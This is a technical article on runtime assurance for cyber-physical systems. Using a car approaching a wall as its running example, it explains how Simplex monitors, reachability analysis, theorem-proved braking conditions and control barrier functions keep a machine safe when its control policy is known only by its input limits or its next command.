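# Verifying safety when a control policy is known only by the limits on its outputs

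## What a safety monitor checks and what it may not know

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a machine safe while it operates, even though nobody has proved its control software safe. Engineers place a trusted component, the monitor, between that software and the brakes, motors or rudders that carry out its commands. The monitor checks the machine's state at short intervals. If leaving the software in control could lead to harm, the monitor switches control to a backup controller, usually something simple such as full braking. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, list applications in road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft and aircraft.

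Papers use different terms for the same components. The policy, which normally chooses the commands, is also called the complex, advanced or primary controller. The monitor is also called the decision module, and the backup controller is also called the safety or baseline controller. An override replaces the policy's command with another one.

Monitors differ in how much information about the policy they use. Some need only the smallest and largest commands that can reach the machine. Others need the policy's next command, its full code, or a record of how it has behaved.

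### A car and a wall

A car on a straight road is heading for a wall. Its state consists of the gap to the wall, d, in metres, and its speed, v, in metres per second. Sensors measure the state, the policy turns it into a command (here an acceleration, u), the car moves, and the sensors measure again. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant model is the set of equations that give the plant's motion under each command. In the car's plant model, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u.

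*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the general form of a system's dynamics as x′ = f(x, u, w), where the next state x′ depends on the current state x, the command u and a disturbance w, such as wind. The policy is a separate function, u = π(x), so an engineer can know f very well without knowing π.

Even when the policy π is unknown, the engineer knows the limits on the control input u. Suppose the brakes and engine can only deliver accelerations between −6 and +3 m/s². These input limits hold for any π.

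The unsafe set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which for the car means d ≤ 0. A state outside this set can still lead unavoidably to harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall and moving at 100 mph (44.7 m/s). A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from speed v takes v/6 seconds to stop and travels v²/12 metres, which is about 167 metres at this speed. The car will reach the wall in roughly 14 milliseconds, and no command within the limits can prevent that.

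When d > v²/12, full braking still stops the car in time. These states form the recoverable set, from which the backup controller keeps the system safe for ever. When 0 < d < v²/12, the car has not crashed yet but is certain to. A monitor that looked only one state ahead for a collision would therefore act too late, because physical systems have inertia, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

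*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes confusing the two groups of states as a common error in applied work. The terminology adds to the confusion because that paper uses "safe set" for all states that meet the constraints now, whereas Hobbs and colleagues reserve the phrase for states that will continue to meet them.

Checking that a system can stay safe for ever takes only a finite calculation. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines recoverability by two conditions. The backup controller must bring the system into a known resting region within a fixed time without breaking a constraint on the way, and it must then hold the system there. For the car, the resting region is standing still in front of the wall, and full braking from 20 m/s reaches it in 3.3 seconds. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers use a holding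 circle instead.

The recoverable set also depends on which backup the designer has chosen. If the car could swerve as well as brake, some states that count as lost above would become recoverable. The monitor tests whether the backup could still rescue the car, not whether the policy is about to crash it, so it may take over from a policy that would have braked in time by itself. Overriding or forbidding behaviour that would have been safe is called conservatism, and most of the disagreement over these monitors is about how much of it to accept.

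### Where the car could be next

No monitor acts continuously. The check interval δ is the longest time the policy can act before the monitor can override it, including delays. Suppose δ is one second, which is long for a real system but keeps the arithmetic simple, and the car is 66 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s.

At full throttle the car covers 21.5 metres in that second and ends at 23 m/s, with a gap of 44.5 metres. Under full braking it covers 17 metres and ends at 14 m/s, with a gap of 49 metres. Every other sequence of permitted commands leaves it somewhere between. These states form the forward reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at, or up to, a given time, under any command and disturbance the designer allows for. The worst is the full-throttle state, from which the car needs 44.1 metres to stop and has 44.5. The policy can therefore issue any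 permitted commands for the next second and the backup will still work.

A backward reachable set contains the states that lead to a chosen target, such as the wall, but "lead to" can mean several things. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines a minimal version, which contains only the states from which the system cannot avoid the target, whatever the command. For the wall, these are the lost states and the crash itself. The paper's maximal version, which suits a target one wants to reach, contains the states from which some controller can steer the system into the target despite the worst disturbances.

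A monitor can test whether the policy could take the car out of the recoverable set within one check interval. This is more useful than testing whether the policy could ever hit the wall, because a car under permanent acceleration hits the wall from anywhere on the road, and a monitor that overrode the policy whenever this was possible would never let the car drive.

### Errors in the safe direction

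Exact reachable sets typically take a lot of computation, so monitors use approximations, and the direction of the error matters. An over-approximation contains every state in the true set and possibly some that the system can never reach. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, the true set does too, but if it intersects the region, the true set may or may not. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) describes the second case as one where the system may enter the unsafe region and safety is not guaranteed.

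Simplifying the calculation can cause a false alarm. Suppose the programmer assumes that the car travels the whole second at 23 m/s, the highest speed it can have by the end. The estimated gap is then 43 metres, less than the 44.1 needed to stop, so the monitor overrides, even though no permitted command could have produced that combination of speed and gap. The simplification can't make the monitor miss a real danger, because the car never travels further than assumed.

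Whether to over-approximate or under-approximate a backward set depends on the target. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) recommends over-approximating the states that could lead to an obstacle and under-approximating the states that lead to a goal. The recoverable set should be treated like the states that lead to a goal and under-approximated. Leaving out a state from which the car could have stopped makes the monitor intervene unnecessarily, while including one from which it can't stop may kill somebody.

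All of this assumes that the plant model is correct. On a wet road where full braking yields 5 m/s² instead of 6, stopping from 23 m/s takes 53 metres. The calculation above, which gave 44.5 metres, would have left the policy in control for a second after which the car might no longer be able to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. The usual remedy is to model a range of possible behaviours, such as braking of anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s², which enlarges the reachable set and shrinks the recoverable set.

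False alarms can also reduce safety. During the development of a collision-avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors are at the other extreme, because reopening for no reason is a small nuisance compared with failing to detect a person.

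### Warning and overriding

That F-16 system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, also shows why a warning is weaker than an override. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The unconscious student could not respond to any of these warnings. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

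A warning works only if the policy reacts to it in time, which a designer cannot assume when the policy is unknown. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore counts a system as runtime assurance only if it has a backup and a switching condition, so an alarm alone does not qualify. For overrides, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) state a no-bypass rule in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, which requires that the policy have no route to the actuators (the parts that physically move the machine) except through the override.

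### Why nobody can read the policy

Engineers often can't prove the policy safe, so the monitor has to guard against more than hardware faults. *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* (Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues, 2011) lists cost, outsourced development, software written without a formal model, and models too large to analyse among the obstacles. Suppose firm A builds a vehicle and firm B supplies the controller as a compiled program. Firm B has good commercial reasons to keep the source code secret. Firm A is responsible if the vehicle crashes, but it can itself inspect only the program's inputs and outputs.

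Even when a learned policy's code and neural network parameters are public, a reader may be unable to tell what the policy will do in a given state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour of large pretrained models as stochastic and opaque, and reports severe scaling problems when engineers apply formal verification to them directly. It proposes a design that keeps a runtime monitor and a verified backup controller beneath all the other components.

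Even when a policy can be proved safe, the proof covers only one version and does not carry over to an update. Wan and colleagues argue that learned components change faster than anyone can recertify the complete system. They want the safety case to rest on the monitor, so that a developer can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the argument. When the policy is a human pilot, as in the F-16, there is no code to verify.

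*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) was motivated by Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial control equipment. After such an attack, the policy that runs may no longer be the one that engineers read and approved. A monitor that relies on knowledge of the original policy would then be using false information. A monitor could still rely on the strength of the brakes, provided the attacker has not reached the monitor as well.

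Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but designers still need some confidence in the policy to begin with.

The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which came out of Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) aimed to let factories and defence systems install new or third-party components without a shutdown, even when the components contained errors. Their safety conditions refer to the state of the plant but not to the internal states of the controllers. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a machine for making semiconductors.

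### Four levels of knowledge

Monitors in the Simplex tradition can differ in how much information about the policy they use. Four levels cover most of the possibilities, and the car example illustrates each one.

1. Input limits only. The monitor has the plant model, the present state and the range from −6 to +3 m/s². It must allow for full throttle during the whole check interval, so at 20 m/s it overrides once the gap falls below about 65.6 metres (21.5 to cover the interval and 44.1 to stop).
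2. Input limits and the next command. Suppose the policy proposes +1 m/s² and the car will hold that value for the full second. It then covers 20.5 metres and ends at 21 m/s, from which it needs 36.8 metres to stop. A gap of 57.3 metres is now enough. A monitor that inspects each proposed command and passes, alters or replaces it is a safety filter, and Schoellig and colleagues stress that such filters remain independent of the policy.
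3. The whole policy. An engineer who has π can combine it with the plant model and prove that the two together stay safe, which is closed-loop verification. If the policy always brakes at 4 m/s² from a gap of 60 metres at 20 m/s, the car stops 10 metres short of the wall, and the engineer can establish this before the car leaves the garage.
4. Data on past behaviour. The engineer cannot read π but has recordings of it. If in a thousand hours it never accelerated at more than +1 m/s² with an obstacle ahead, the monitor might use that figure in place of +3.

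At least when the policy is deterministic and the car holds each command until the next check, knowing the whole policy adds nothing to knowing the next command over a single check interval. The rest of the policy helps only with later intervals. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a corresponding distinction in earlier work on backward sets, between the states that reach a target under any admissible command and those that reach it under one particular neural network.

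Information beyond the input limits lets a monitor compute a smaller reachable set, but each addition relies on a new assumption that could be false. A filter's check applies only if the brakes receive the command it inspected, and a proof about the policy applies only if the car runs that same policy. Recordings of past driving are weaker support than either, because a thousand hours without hard acceleration don't rule out full throttle in the next hour. A limit estimated from recordings holds at best with some probability.

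## The case for relying on input limits alone

A monitor that has only the plant model, the current state and the input limits can guarantee that a machine never enters its unsafe set. This guarantee, which takes only a few lines to prove, covers every policy whose commands stay inside the limits, including policies that nobody has written yet.

### The override rule and its proof

At each check, the monitor computes every state the system could reach within δ under any sequence of commands inside the limits. If all of these states are recoverable, the policy stays in control until the next check; otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

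Write R for the recoverable set and Reach≤δ(x) for the states that the system can reach from x at any time up to δ. The policy may stay in charge at x exactly when

Reach≤δ(x) ⊆ R.

The proof is by induction over the checks. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state and is also in one at some later check. If the test passes, the system stays inside R until the next check, whatever the policy does. No recoverable state is unsafe, so no harm occurs in between, and the state at the next check is again recoverable. If the test fails, the backup takes over from a recoverable state and, by the definition of "recoverable", keeps the system safe forever.

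The backup can also return control to the policy. If its commands depend only on the current state, every state along its path is recoverable because the rest of the path is safe, so the induction can resume as soon as the test passes again.

The period δ that each check covers must include any delay before the backup takes over. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.8 seconds and the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after a failed check. The policy still controls the car during those 0.2 seconds, but the previous check covered a full second and so already included them. No earlier check covers the delay after the first one, so the machine should start under the backup and switch to the policy only after a successful check.

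The rule considers *all* permitted commands until the next check, and *one* fixed backup controller afterwards. Extending "all commands" to the whole future gives the useless monitor that never lets a car drive. Weakening "all" to "some" is worse. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the wall and with one second between checks, would pass the weakened rule because full braking stops it in 33.3 metres. But nothing known about the policy rules out full throttle, which would leave the car 18.5 metres from the wall at the next check and needing 44.1 metres to stop.

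In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues present the same induction as two lemmas: the system stays safe between checks, and every state the monitor samples is recoverable. Their monitor also reads the policy's current command, but they note that conservative bounds can be used instead.

Their test looks slightly weaker than the rule above because it requires the states between checks only to be safe, and the states at the next check to be recoverable. The two tests agree when the monitor allows for every command within the limits and the backup's commands also lie within them. From any state between checks, the policy could issue the same commands as the backup. The test has already established that this path avoids the unsafe set and reaches a recoverable state by the next check, so the backup could have rescued the system from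 the intermediate state too.

### The braking formula

For the car, the rule reduces to one inequality. Let v be the speed, A the greatest acceleration and b the braking rate of the backup. The stopping distance is v²/2b, so the margin, meaning the road left over if the car began an emergency stop now, is d − v²/2b.

While the car moves with acceleration a, the gap shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance changes at rate va/b, so the margin falls at rate v(1 + a/b). Under full braking, a equals −b and the margin stays constant, because the car uses up exactly the distance set aside for stopping. Full throttle makes the margin fall fastest because it gives the largest a and the largest v at every later moment, so one calculation with a = A throughout covers infinitely many possible command sequences.

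In the time δ at full throttle, the car travels vδ + Aδ²/2 metres, and each metre costs 1 + A/b metres of margin. The gap must therefore exceed

v²/2b + (1 + A/b)(vδ + Aδ²/2).

With A = 3 and b = 6 m/s², each metre travelled at full throttle reduces the margin by 1.5 metres. One metre is the distance travelled, and the other half metre is the extra stopping distance at the higher speed.

| Speed | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 s | δ = 1 s |
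|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 9.9 m | 25.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 36.4 m | 65.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 75.0 m | 79.5 m | 122.3 m |

No real monitor reaches δ = 0, but the column gives the distance that even a perfect monitor would have to reserve for braking. At 20 m/s, a monitor that can step in within a tenth of a second needs 9% more than that, and one with an interval of one second needs almost twice as much. In this example, then, most of the extra distance needed because the policy is unknown comes from checking slowly.

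The same pattern holds for a stationary car. With δ = 1 second, the monitor can't let the policy control the car within 2.25 metres of the wall, which would make parking awkward. With δ = 0.1 seconds, that distance falls to about two centimetres.

In *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (2015), Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues derive the same formula for a car that must stop at a stop sign. They warn against replacing it with the plain stopping distance plus a fixed allowance. The extra distance grows with speed, so no constant is large enough for every case.

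They also treat brakes of uncertain strength, where the engineer knows only the range of possible braking rates. The formula then has to use the lowest rate in that range. For brakes that deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², the gap needed at 20 m/s and δ = 1 second rises from 65.6 to 87.6 metres. More information about the policy would not remove this 22-metre increase, because it comes from uncertainty about the plant.

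### Computing the switching set

Most machines have no such simple formula. For plants with linear dynamics and a linear backup controller, engineers could already derive the switching condition from Lyapunov theory, which uses a function of the state that decreases over time, like stored energy. Yang and colleagues describe this approach as computationally efficient but limited in applicability.

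Bak and colleagues set out in 2011 to handle hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, such as a gearbox changing gear. They called the result a sandbox, a verified wrapper around a controller that nobody has verified. It works from the following set of states, in which the monitor must switch to the backup:

BackReach≤δ(BackReach(U, SC), CC′).

In the inner part of the expression, U is the unsafe set and SC is the safety controller, or backup. BackReach(U, SC) contains every state from which the system could still reach U at some time with the backup in charge. The outer part contains the states from which the system could enter BackReach(U, SC) within δ under CC′.

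Bak and colleagues replaced CC, presumably the complex controller (the policy), with CC′, a stand-in that may output anything in the actuators' range. The calculation therefore doesn't use the actual policy.

This restates the override rule in terms of the states that fail it. A state lies outside the switching set exactly when every state that permitted commands can reach from it within δ is recoverable. For the car at 20 m/s with δ = 1 second, the inner set contains gaps up to 33.3 metres and the outer set contains gaps up to 65.6 metres.

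The inner set has no time limit, so simulating the system for a fixed period won't find it. Bak and colleagues used a fixpoint algorithm, which repeats one step until the result stops changing. In outline, the program divides the state space into finitely many cells and marks those that touch the unsafe set. The repeated step then marks every cell from which the backup might lead to a marked cell. A second stage works backwards from the marked cells in the same way, but it allows every command in the actuator range and goes back only as far as δ.

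With coarse cells, the program marks some safe states as dangerous, because it must mark a whole cell if any part of it is dangerous. These errors don't compromise safety, but they cause unnecessary overrides. Finer cells reduce the errors but require more computation, and Bak and colleagues left the choice of cell size to the engineer.

Yang and colleagues describe this method as completely offline. The calculation runs before the machine moves, so the time it takes does not add to δ. Bak and colleagues also built a toolkit that generates the sandbox's source code from models in Simulink and Stateflow, two widely used engineering tools.

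The number of cells becomes a problem for machines with many state variables. Halving the width of the cells along each axis multiplies their number by four for two state variables and by 64 for six. Yang and colleagues report that the computational demands of reachability methods remain prohibitive in many cases. They add that over-approximation errors tend to grow with the time horizon, which is a particular problem for the inner set because its horizon is infinite.

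Their own remedy is to find the recoverable set with a barrier certificate and keep reachability analysis for the short interval δ. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is positive throughout the unsafe set, is zero or negative at the start, and can't rise above zero while the backup is running. The states where it equals zero form a boundary that the system can't cross.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a water tank that is unsafe when its level falls to 0 or reaches 11. Software found a certificate in 1.1 seconds, and a separate program confirmed it in 0.2 seconds. The recoverable levels ran from 0.04 to 10.97, nearly the whole safe range. If the pump and valves can change the level by at most one unit per unit of time and δ is 0.5, the override rule lets any policy control the tank while the level is between 0.54 and 10.47.

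In their second example, a car approaches a stop sign at position 11.3. The software found a usable certificate only after they moved the sign 1.3 units closer to the car in the calculation. A monitor built on that certificate would lose those 1.3 units because of the numerical method, even with perfect knowledge of the policy.

Sandboxes of this kind assume a plant that is deterministic apart from bounded disturbances. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) extends the idea to plants whose motion is partly random.

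### Proofs that leave the command open

Theorem provers, which are programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, can also provide the same guarantee. The proof keeps A, b and δ as symbols, so it holds for all their values, whereas a grid of cells needs numbers from the start. Much of this work uses differential dynamic logic, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed for reasoning about programs that control physical motion.

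*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lets a car's controller accelerate at A or brake at b, without specifying which it does. The controller can accelerate only if a test succeeds, but it can always brake. The paper adds that systems are rarely safe without a bound on the controller's reaction time, which δ provides in the override rule.

Quesel and colleagues go from two options to a continuous range. Their model contains the instruction

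a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A).

The first half of the program assigns an arbitrary real number to the acceleration, and the second half discards every run where that number is outside the limits. A proof about this program therefore covers every acceleration within the limits, even if the value changes each time the controller runs. The model allows the arbitrary choice only if the gap satisfies the braking formula. Otherwise the car must brake or, if it has already stopped, stay where it is.

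The proof uses the same induction over checks, in a form that a machine can verify. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after each cycle of the controller and the plant. For the stop sign, the invariant is that the car can still brake in time. The prover must show that the invariant holds at the start, that each cycle preserves it, and that it implies safety.

A failed proof can also help reveal a missing condition. Quesel and colleagues removed the condition for accelerating and had the software attempt the proof. After some algebra, one of the goals it couldn't prove was almost identical to the missing braking condition. The software also produced a counterexample in which a car starts 23 units before the sign at a speed of 986 and is well past it a tenth of a time unit later. These values are unrealistic for a car, but nothing in the model excluded them.

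Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, brought the idea closer to a product. Selvaraj worked at Zenseact, which develops automated driving software. In their first model, the policy may request any acceleration between two bounds, and the monitor applies the braking formula before letting the request through. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the car never moves at or beyond the critical position. They point out that the proof does not depend on the policy's implementation, so it also holds for learning-based policies.

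Their model allows the critical position, unlike a wall, to change arbitrarily from one cycle to the next, provided it never comes closer than the car's current stopping distance. In a second model, the car has to slow to a given speed rather than stop, such as 10 m/s at the start of a bend. With the numbers used above and δ = 1 second, a car at 20 m/s needs 57.3 metres to slow to 10 m/s, compared with 65.6 metres to stop.

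The guarantee also depends on the rest of the vehicle. Selvaraj and colleagues turned the assumptions of their first model into written requirements for other components. The policy's requests must stay within the bounds, the perception software must never report an obstacle too late for the car to stop, and the brakes must carry out each request accurately. The model also assumes that the car never rolls backwards, which excludes some steep and slippery roads. The researchers concede that disturbances and delays often make it difficult for real vehicles to follow requests accurately.

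In these models, the test −B ≤ a ≤ A discards every run in which the policy breaks the limits, so the proof does not cover those runs. The test does not keep the policy within the limits. Quesel and colleagues give the extreme case of a test that no number can pass. It discards every run, so the safety claim is true only because there are no runs left to violate it.

Their cruise-control example has a similar flaw in the plant model. If the model describes the car's motion only up to the target speed, an engineer can "prove" that the car never exceeds it, even with a controller that always accelerates. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) studies two modelling errors that let a faulty controller pass a proof, and establishes conditions that rule them out. Its test cases include a faulty and a correct version of a safety controller for automated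 driving. A machine-checked proof excludes mistakes in the reasoning, but somebody still has to compare the model with the car.

Whether a safety theorem covers an unknown policy also depends on which player chooses the acceleration. In the driving example of *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020), a player called Angel, who is trying to stay safe, chooses any acceleration between −B and A, and an opponent called Demon chooses how long each control cycle lasts. The theorem therefore establishes that *some* way of choosing accelerations is safe, although the range is the same as in the stop-sign model. That is the right result for somebody designing a backup, but for an unknown policy Demon has to choose the acceleration, so that the theorem covers every choice within the limits.

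The game also requires Angel to reach a goal, because safety alone has trivial solutions such as never moving. The override rule has no such requirement, so the proof still holds for a policy that triggers the backup at every opportunity and leaves the car standing safely at the roadside.

An engineer applying the rule can reasonably use theorem proving for the recoverable set, which concerns unlimited time, and reachability analysis for the check interval, which is short. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) compares the two techniques. Theorem proving covers unlimited time and is done beforehand, leaving a condition that the vehicle can evaluate very quickly. It takes more human effort as the vehicle model grows more complex, so its users tend to keep the model simple. Reachability analysis handles details such as tyre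 forces better, but it needs heavy computation on board and covers only a short time ahead.

### A guarantee that outlives the policy

The main advantage of relying on input limits alone is that the proof does not depend on the policy. It uses only the plant model, the input limits, the check interval and the backup. If these stay the same, the guarantee holds however the policy changes.

Retraining a policy therefore leaves the guarantee intact. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety mechanism does not become harder to verify as the policy grows more complex.

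The same argument covers bugs. The policy might freeze at full throttle, mistake metres for feet or send random numbers. Each of these bugs produces some sequence of commands, and the monitor's check already accounts for every sequence within the limits.

The guarantee also covers the attacks on control software that concerned Mohan and colleagues. The override rule is designed for the worst command at every moment, so an attacker who takes over the policy can't defeat it by knowing the rule or by waiting for the worst moment to issue the worst command. The same is true of a learned policy that training has accidentally made good at exploiting gaps in a monitor. An attacker would have to bypass the monitor, slow it down beyond δ, or change the limits themselves.

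Another argument is that the monitor loses less than one might expect by relying on input limits alone. This argument rests on the viability kernel, the largest set of states within which some permitted controller can keep the system for ever without breaking a safety constraint. The plant model, the input limits and the unsafe set determine the kernel, so an engineer can know it completely without seeing the policy's code.

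By definition, no controller can avoid harm from a state outside the kernel. Every safe policy therefore stays inside it, and even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the policy could not safely let it leave. For the car and the wall, full braking is the best possible backup, so the kernel consists of all states with d > v²/2b. At 20 m/s, this means any gap above 33.3 metres. The monitor with δ = 0.1 seconds leaves the policy in control down to 36.4 metres, so knowing more about the policy could reduce that distance by at most 3.1 metres. This difference shrinks towards zero as the checks become faster.

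This argument is strong for the car, but it depends on the backup being as good as the physics allows. If the road has room to swerve, the kernel also contains states from which braking alone would fail. A monitor whose backup only brakes will override a policy that was about to steer round the obstacle, and faster checks won't prevent this. The engineer can add swerving to the backup, which makes the backup harder to verify but still keeps the proof independent of the policy. Alternatively, the engineer can show that the policy will swerve, but that requires knowing more about the policy than its output limits. The size of these losses in practice has to be measured.

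Researchers can also use these models to prove safety before they train a neural network controller. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a control envelope, a rule stating which accelerations between −B and A are acceptable in each state. The envelope as a whole can be proved safe for unlimited time. Always braking would satisfy it, but a neural network may learn to balance braking against other aims, such as not falling behind.

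### Without an override

Everything so far depends on the backup being able to take over. Without the backup, the input limits still restrict where the car can be, but the range of possible positions grows every second. A car that starts at 20 m/s will be between 17 and 21.5 metres ahead after one second. After five seconds, it may have braked to a stop at 33.3 metres or, at full throttle, be 137.5 metres ahead. After ten seconds, it may be as far as 350 metres ahead. In a realistic model, air resistance and a top speed would slow this growth, but on an open road the range would still widen for as long as the car could keep moving.

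This growth doesn't matter when there is an override, because the monitor predicts only δ ahead and starts again from a new measurement at the next check. Without an override, a proof must cover all commands within the limits for the entire future. One policy within the limits accelerates forever and hits any wall on the road, so no proof from the limits alone can show that the car will never hit the wall.

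The limits can establish any fact that holds for every policy that obeys them. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, no policy can bring it to a wall 200 metres away within five seconds, and no policy can stop it from hitting a wall 30 metres away. An engineer can use the earliest possible crash time to judge how long there is to act, but this time can mislead. With a gap of 66 metres, the earliest possible crash is 2.7 seconds away, but at full throttle the car leaves the recoverable set after 1.0 seconds, and braking can then no longer prevent a crash.

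A permanent guarantee without an override is possible when the machine is physically unable to do the harm. A robot arm bolted to the floor with a reach of 80 centimetres can't hit someone who stays two metres away, whatever its software does. Engineers can sometimes arrange this by fitting a smaller motor or a mechanical stop. A car that is useful on a road will always be able to hit something, so without an override, any proof that it won't has to use facts about the policy.

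## The case for also checking the next command

A safety filter reads each command before the machine carries it out. The filter still has no information about how the policy produced the command, but it only has to predict the effect of that command, instead of allowing for the worst possible command at every moment until the next check.

### The car at 50 metres

Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with one second between checks. A monitor that uses only the output limits requires a gap of 65.6 metres, so it overrides the policy. But the policy's next command may be −6 m/s², the hardest braking available. If the car holds that command for the full second, it travels 17 metres and slows to 14 m/s, from which it can stop in another 16.3 metres. A filter that also checks the next command allows it, because the car needs only 33.3 metres to stop.

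In this case the override would change little, because the backup brakes just as hard as the policy. The difference matters more for gentler commands. If the policy proposes an acceleration a, and the car is still moving at the end of the interval, the braking formula applies with a in place of the maximum A:

v²/2b + (1 + a/b)(vδ + aδ²/2).

| Proposed acceleration | Gap needed at 20 m/s, δ = 1 s | Result at 50 m |
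|---|---|---|
| +3 m/s² | 65.6 m | fails |
| 0 | 53.3 m | fails |
| −1 m/s² | 49.6 m | passes |
| −3 m/s² | 42.6 m | passes |
| −6 m/s² | 33.3 m | passes |

At 50 metres, every command from −6 to about −0.89 m/s² passes. A policy that slows down gradually can therefore keep control in a state where the limits-only monitor would have braked hard.

The safety proof is the same induction over checks as before. The filter passes a command only if the car stays safe during the interval and is in a recoverable state at its end. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a command that meets this condition, which the backup can always provide.

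Reading the command also changes which limits the proof depends on. The proof no longer relies on the engine delivering at most +3 m/s², because the filter uses the acceleration the policy has commanded. It still relies on the brakes delivering 6 m/s², because the backup needs them. If the policy commanded −10 m/s² and the filter used that number, it would predict more braking than the car can deliver. Hobbs and colleagues describe clamping functions, which move a command outside the limits to the nearest permitted value. Clamping the command before predicting the motion avoids this error.

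A filter's first aim is safety. Hobbs and colleagues add a second, which is to stay as close as possible to the policy's proposed command. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a fallback policy (the backup), a monitor that tests the proposed command, and an intervention scheme that sets what to send instead if the test fails. The main designs differ in how they test whether the command leads to a recoverable state and in how they intervene.

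### Computing the value of every state in advance

For the car, a formula gives the margin, d − v²/12. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which takes its name from the equations it solves, computes an equivalent number for machines that have no such formula. It starts from a function l(x) that measures how far a state is from harm. For the car, this is the gap d. The value of a state is then

V(x) = max over permitted command signals of (min over future times of l).

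V is the smallest distance from harm that the machine would ever reach if the best possible controller took over now. At 50 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, that controller brakes fully and stops with 16.7 metres left, so V is 16.7. If V is negative, no controller can prevent the harm. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the viability kernel.

The calculation begins with a horizon of zero seconds, at which V is the present distance. The program then extends the horizon in small steps. At each step, for each state, it finds the command that leads to the best value one step later and keeps the smaller of that value and the present distance. For the car at 50 metres, V falls from 50 to 33 with a horizon of one second, 22 with two and 17 with three, and then settles at 16.7 because the car has stopped. Wang and colleagues note that V converges in this way for many systems of interest.

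The value function also supplies the backup. In each state, the best command is the one that makes V rise fastest or fall most slowly, which for the car is full braking.

If a monitor could act at every instant, it would not need to read the command. It could leave the policy in charge until V reached zero and then switch to the backup. If it checks only at intervals, it has to predict the motion under the proposed command and test V at the end of the interval. For example, a proposed command of −1 m/s² at 50 metres passes because it leaves a margin of about 0.4 metres.

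The test takes almost no time, because the filter only looks up a number. Computing V beforehand on a grid of states takes much more computation, because each extra state variable multiplies the number of grid points, as it does the number of cells in the sandbox. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about six variables.

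Their own approach approximates V with a neural network. They estimate V at many states by simulating sampled command sequences and keeping the best result, then train the network to match these estimates and satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They applied the method to a racing car with 7 state variables, a quadrotor with 13 and an artificial system with 40. The network can be wrong, so they correct it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses test samples to bound an error with a chosen probability. The resulting assurance is probabilistic, which is weaker than the proof an exact value function would give.

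### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function, b(x), is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it, which is the opposite sign convention from the barrier certificates that Yang and colleagues used. Their certificates describe what happens under one fixed backup. A control barrier function requires only that every safe state has *some* command that stops b from falling too fast. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition for a system that moves in discrete steps:

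b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. A simple choice is α(r) = γr, with γ between 0 and 1, which lets each step use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. Since b can then never go from positive to negative, the car stays in the safe set. The filter chooses the command closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality.

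Suppose the policy proposes holding a steady 20 m/s at 50 metres from the wall, where the margin b is 16.7 metres. With γ = 1, the filter may use up the whole margin in one step, so it changes the proposed acceleration from 0 to −0.89 m/s². At the next check no margin remains, and the car must brake fully until it stops at the wall. With γ = 0.5, at least half the margin must remain after the step, which requires an acceleration of −3.28 m/s² straight away. A smaller γ makes the car brake earlier and more evenly, but it also makes the filter change safe proposals such as −1 m/s².

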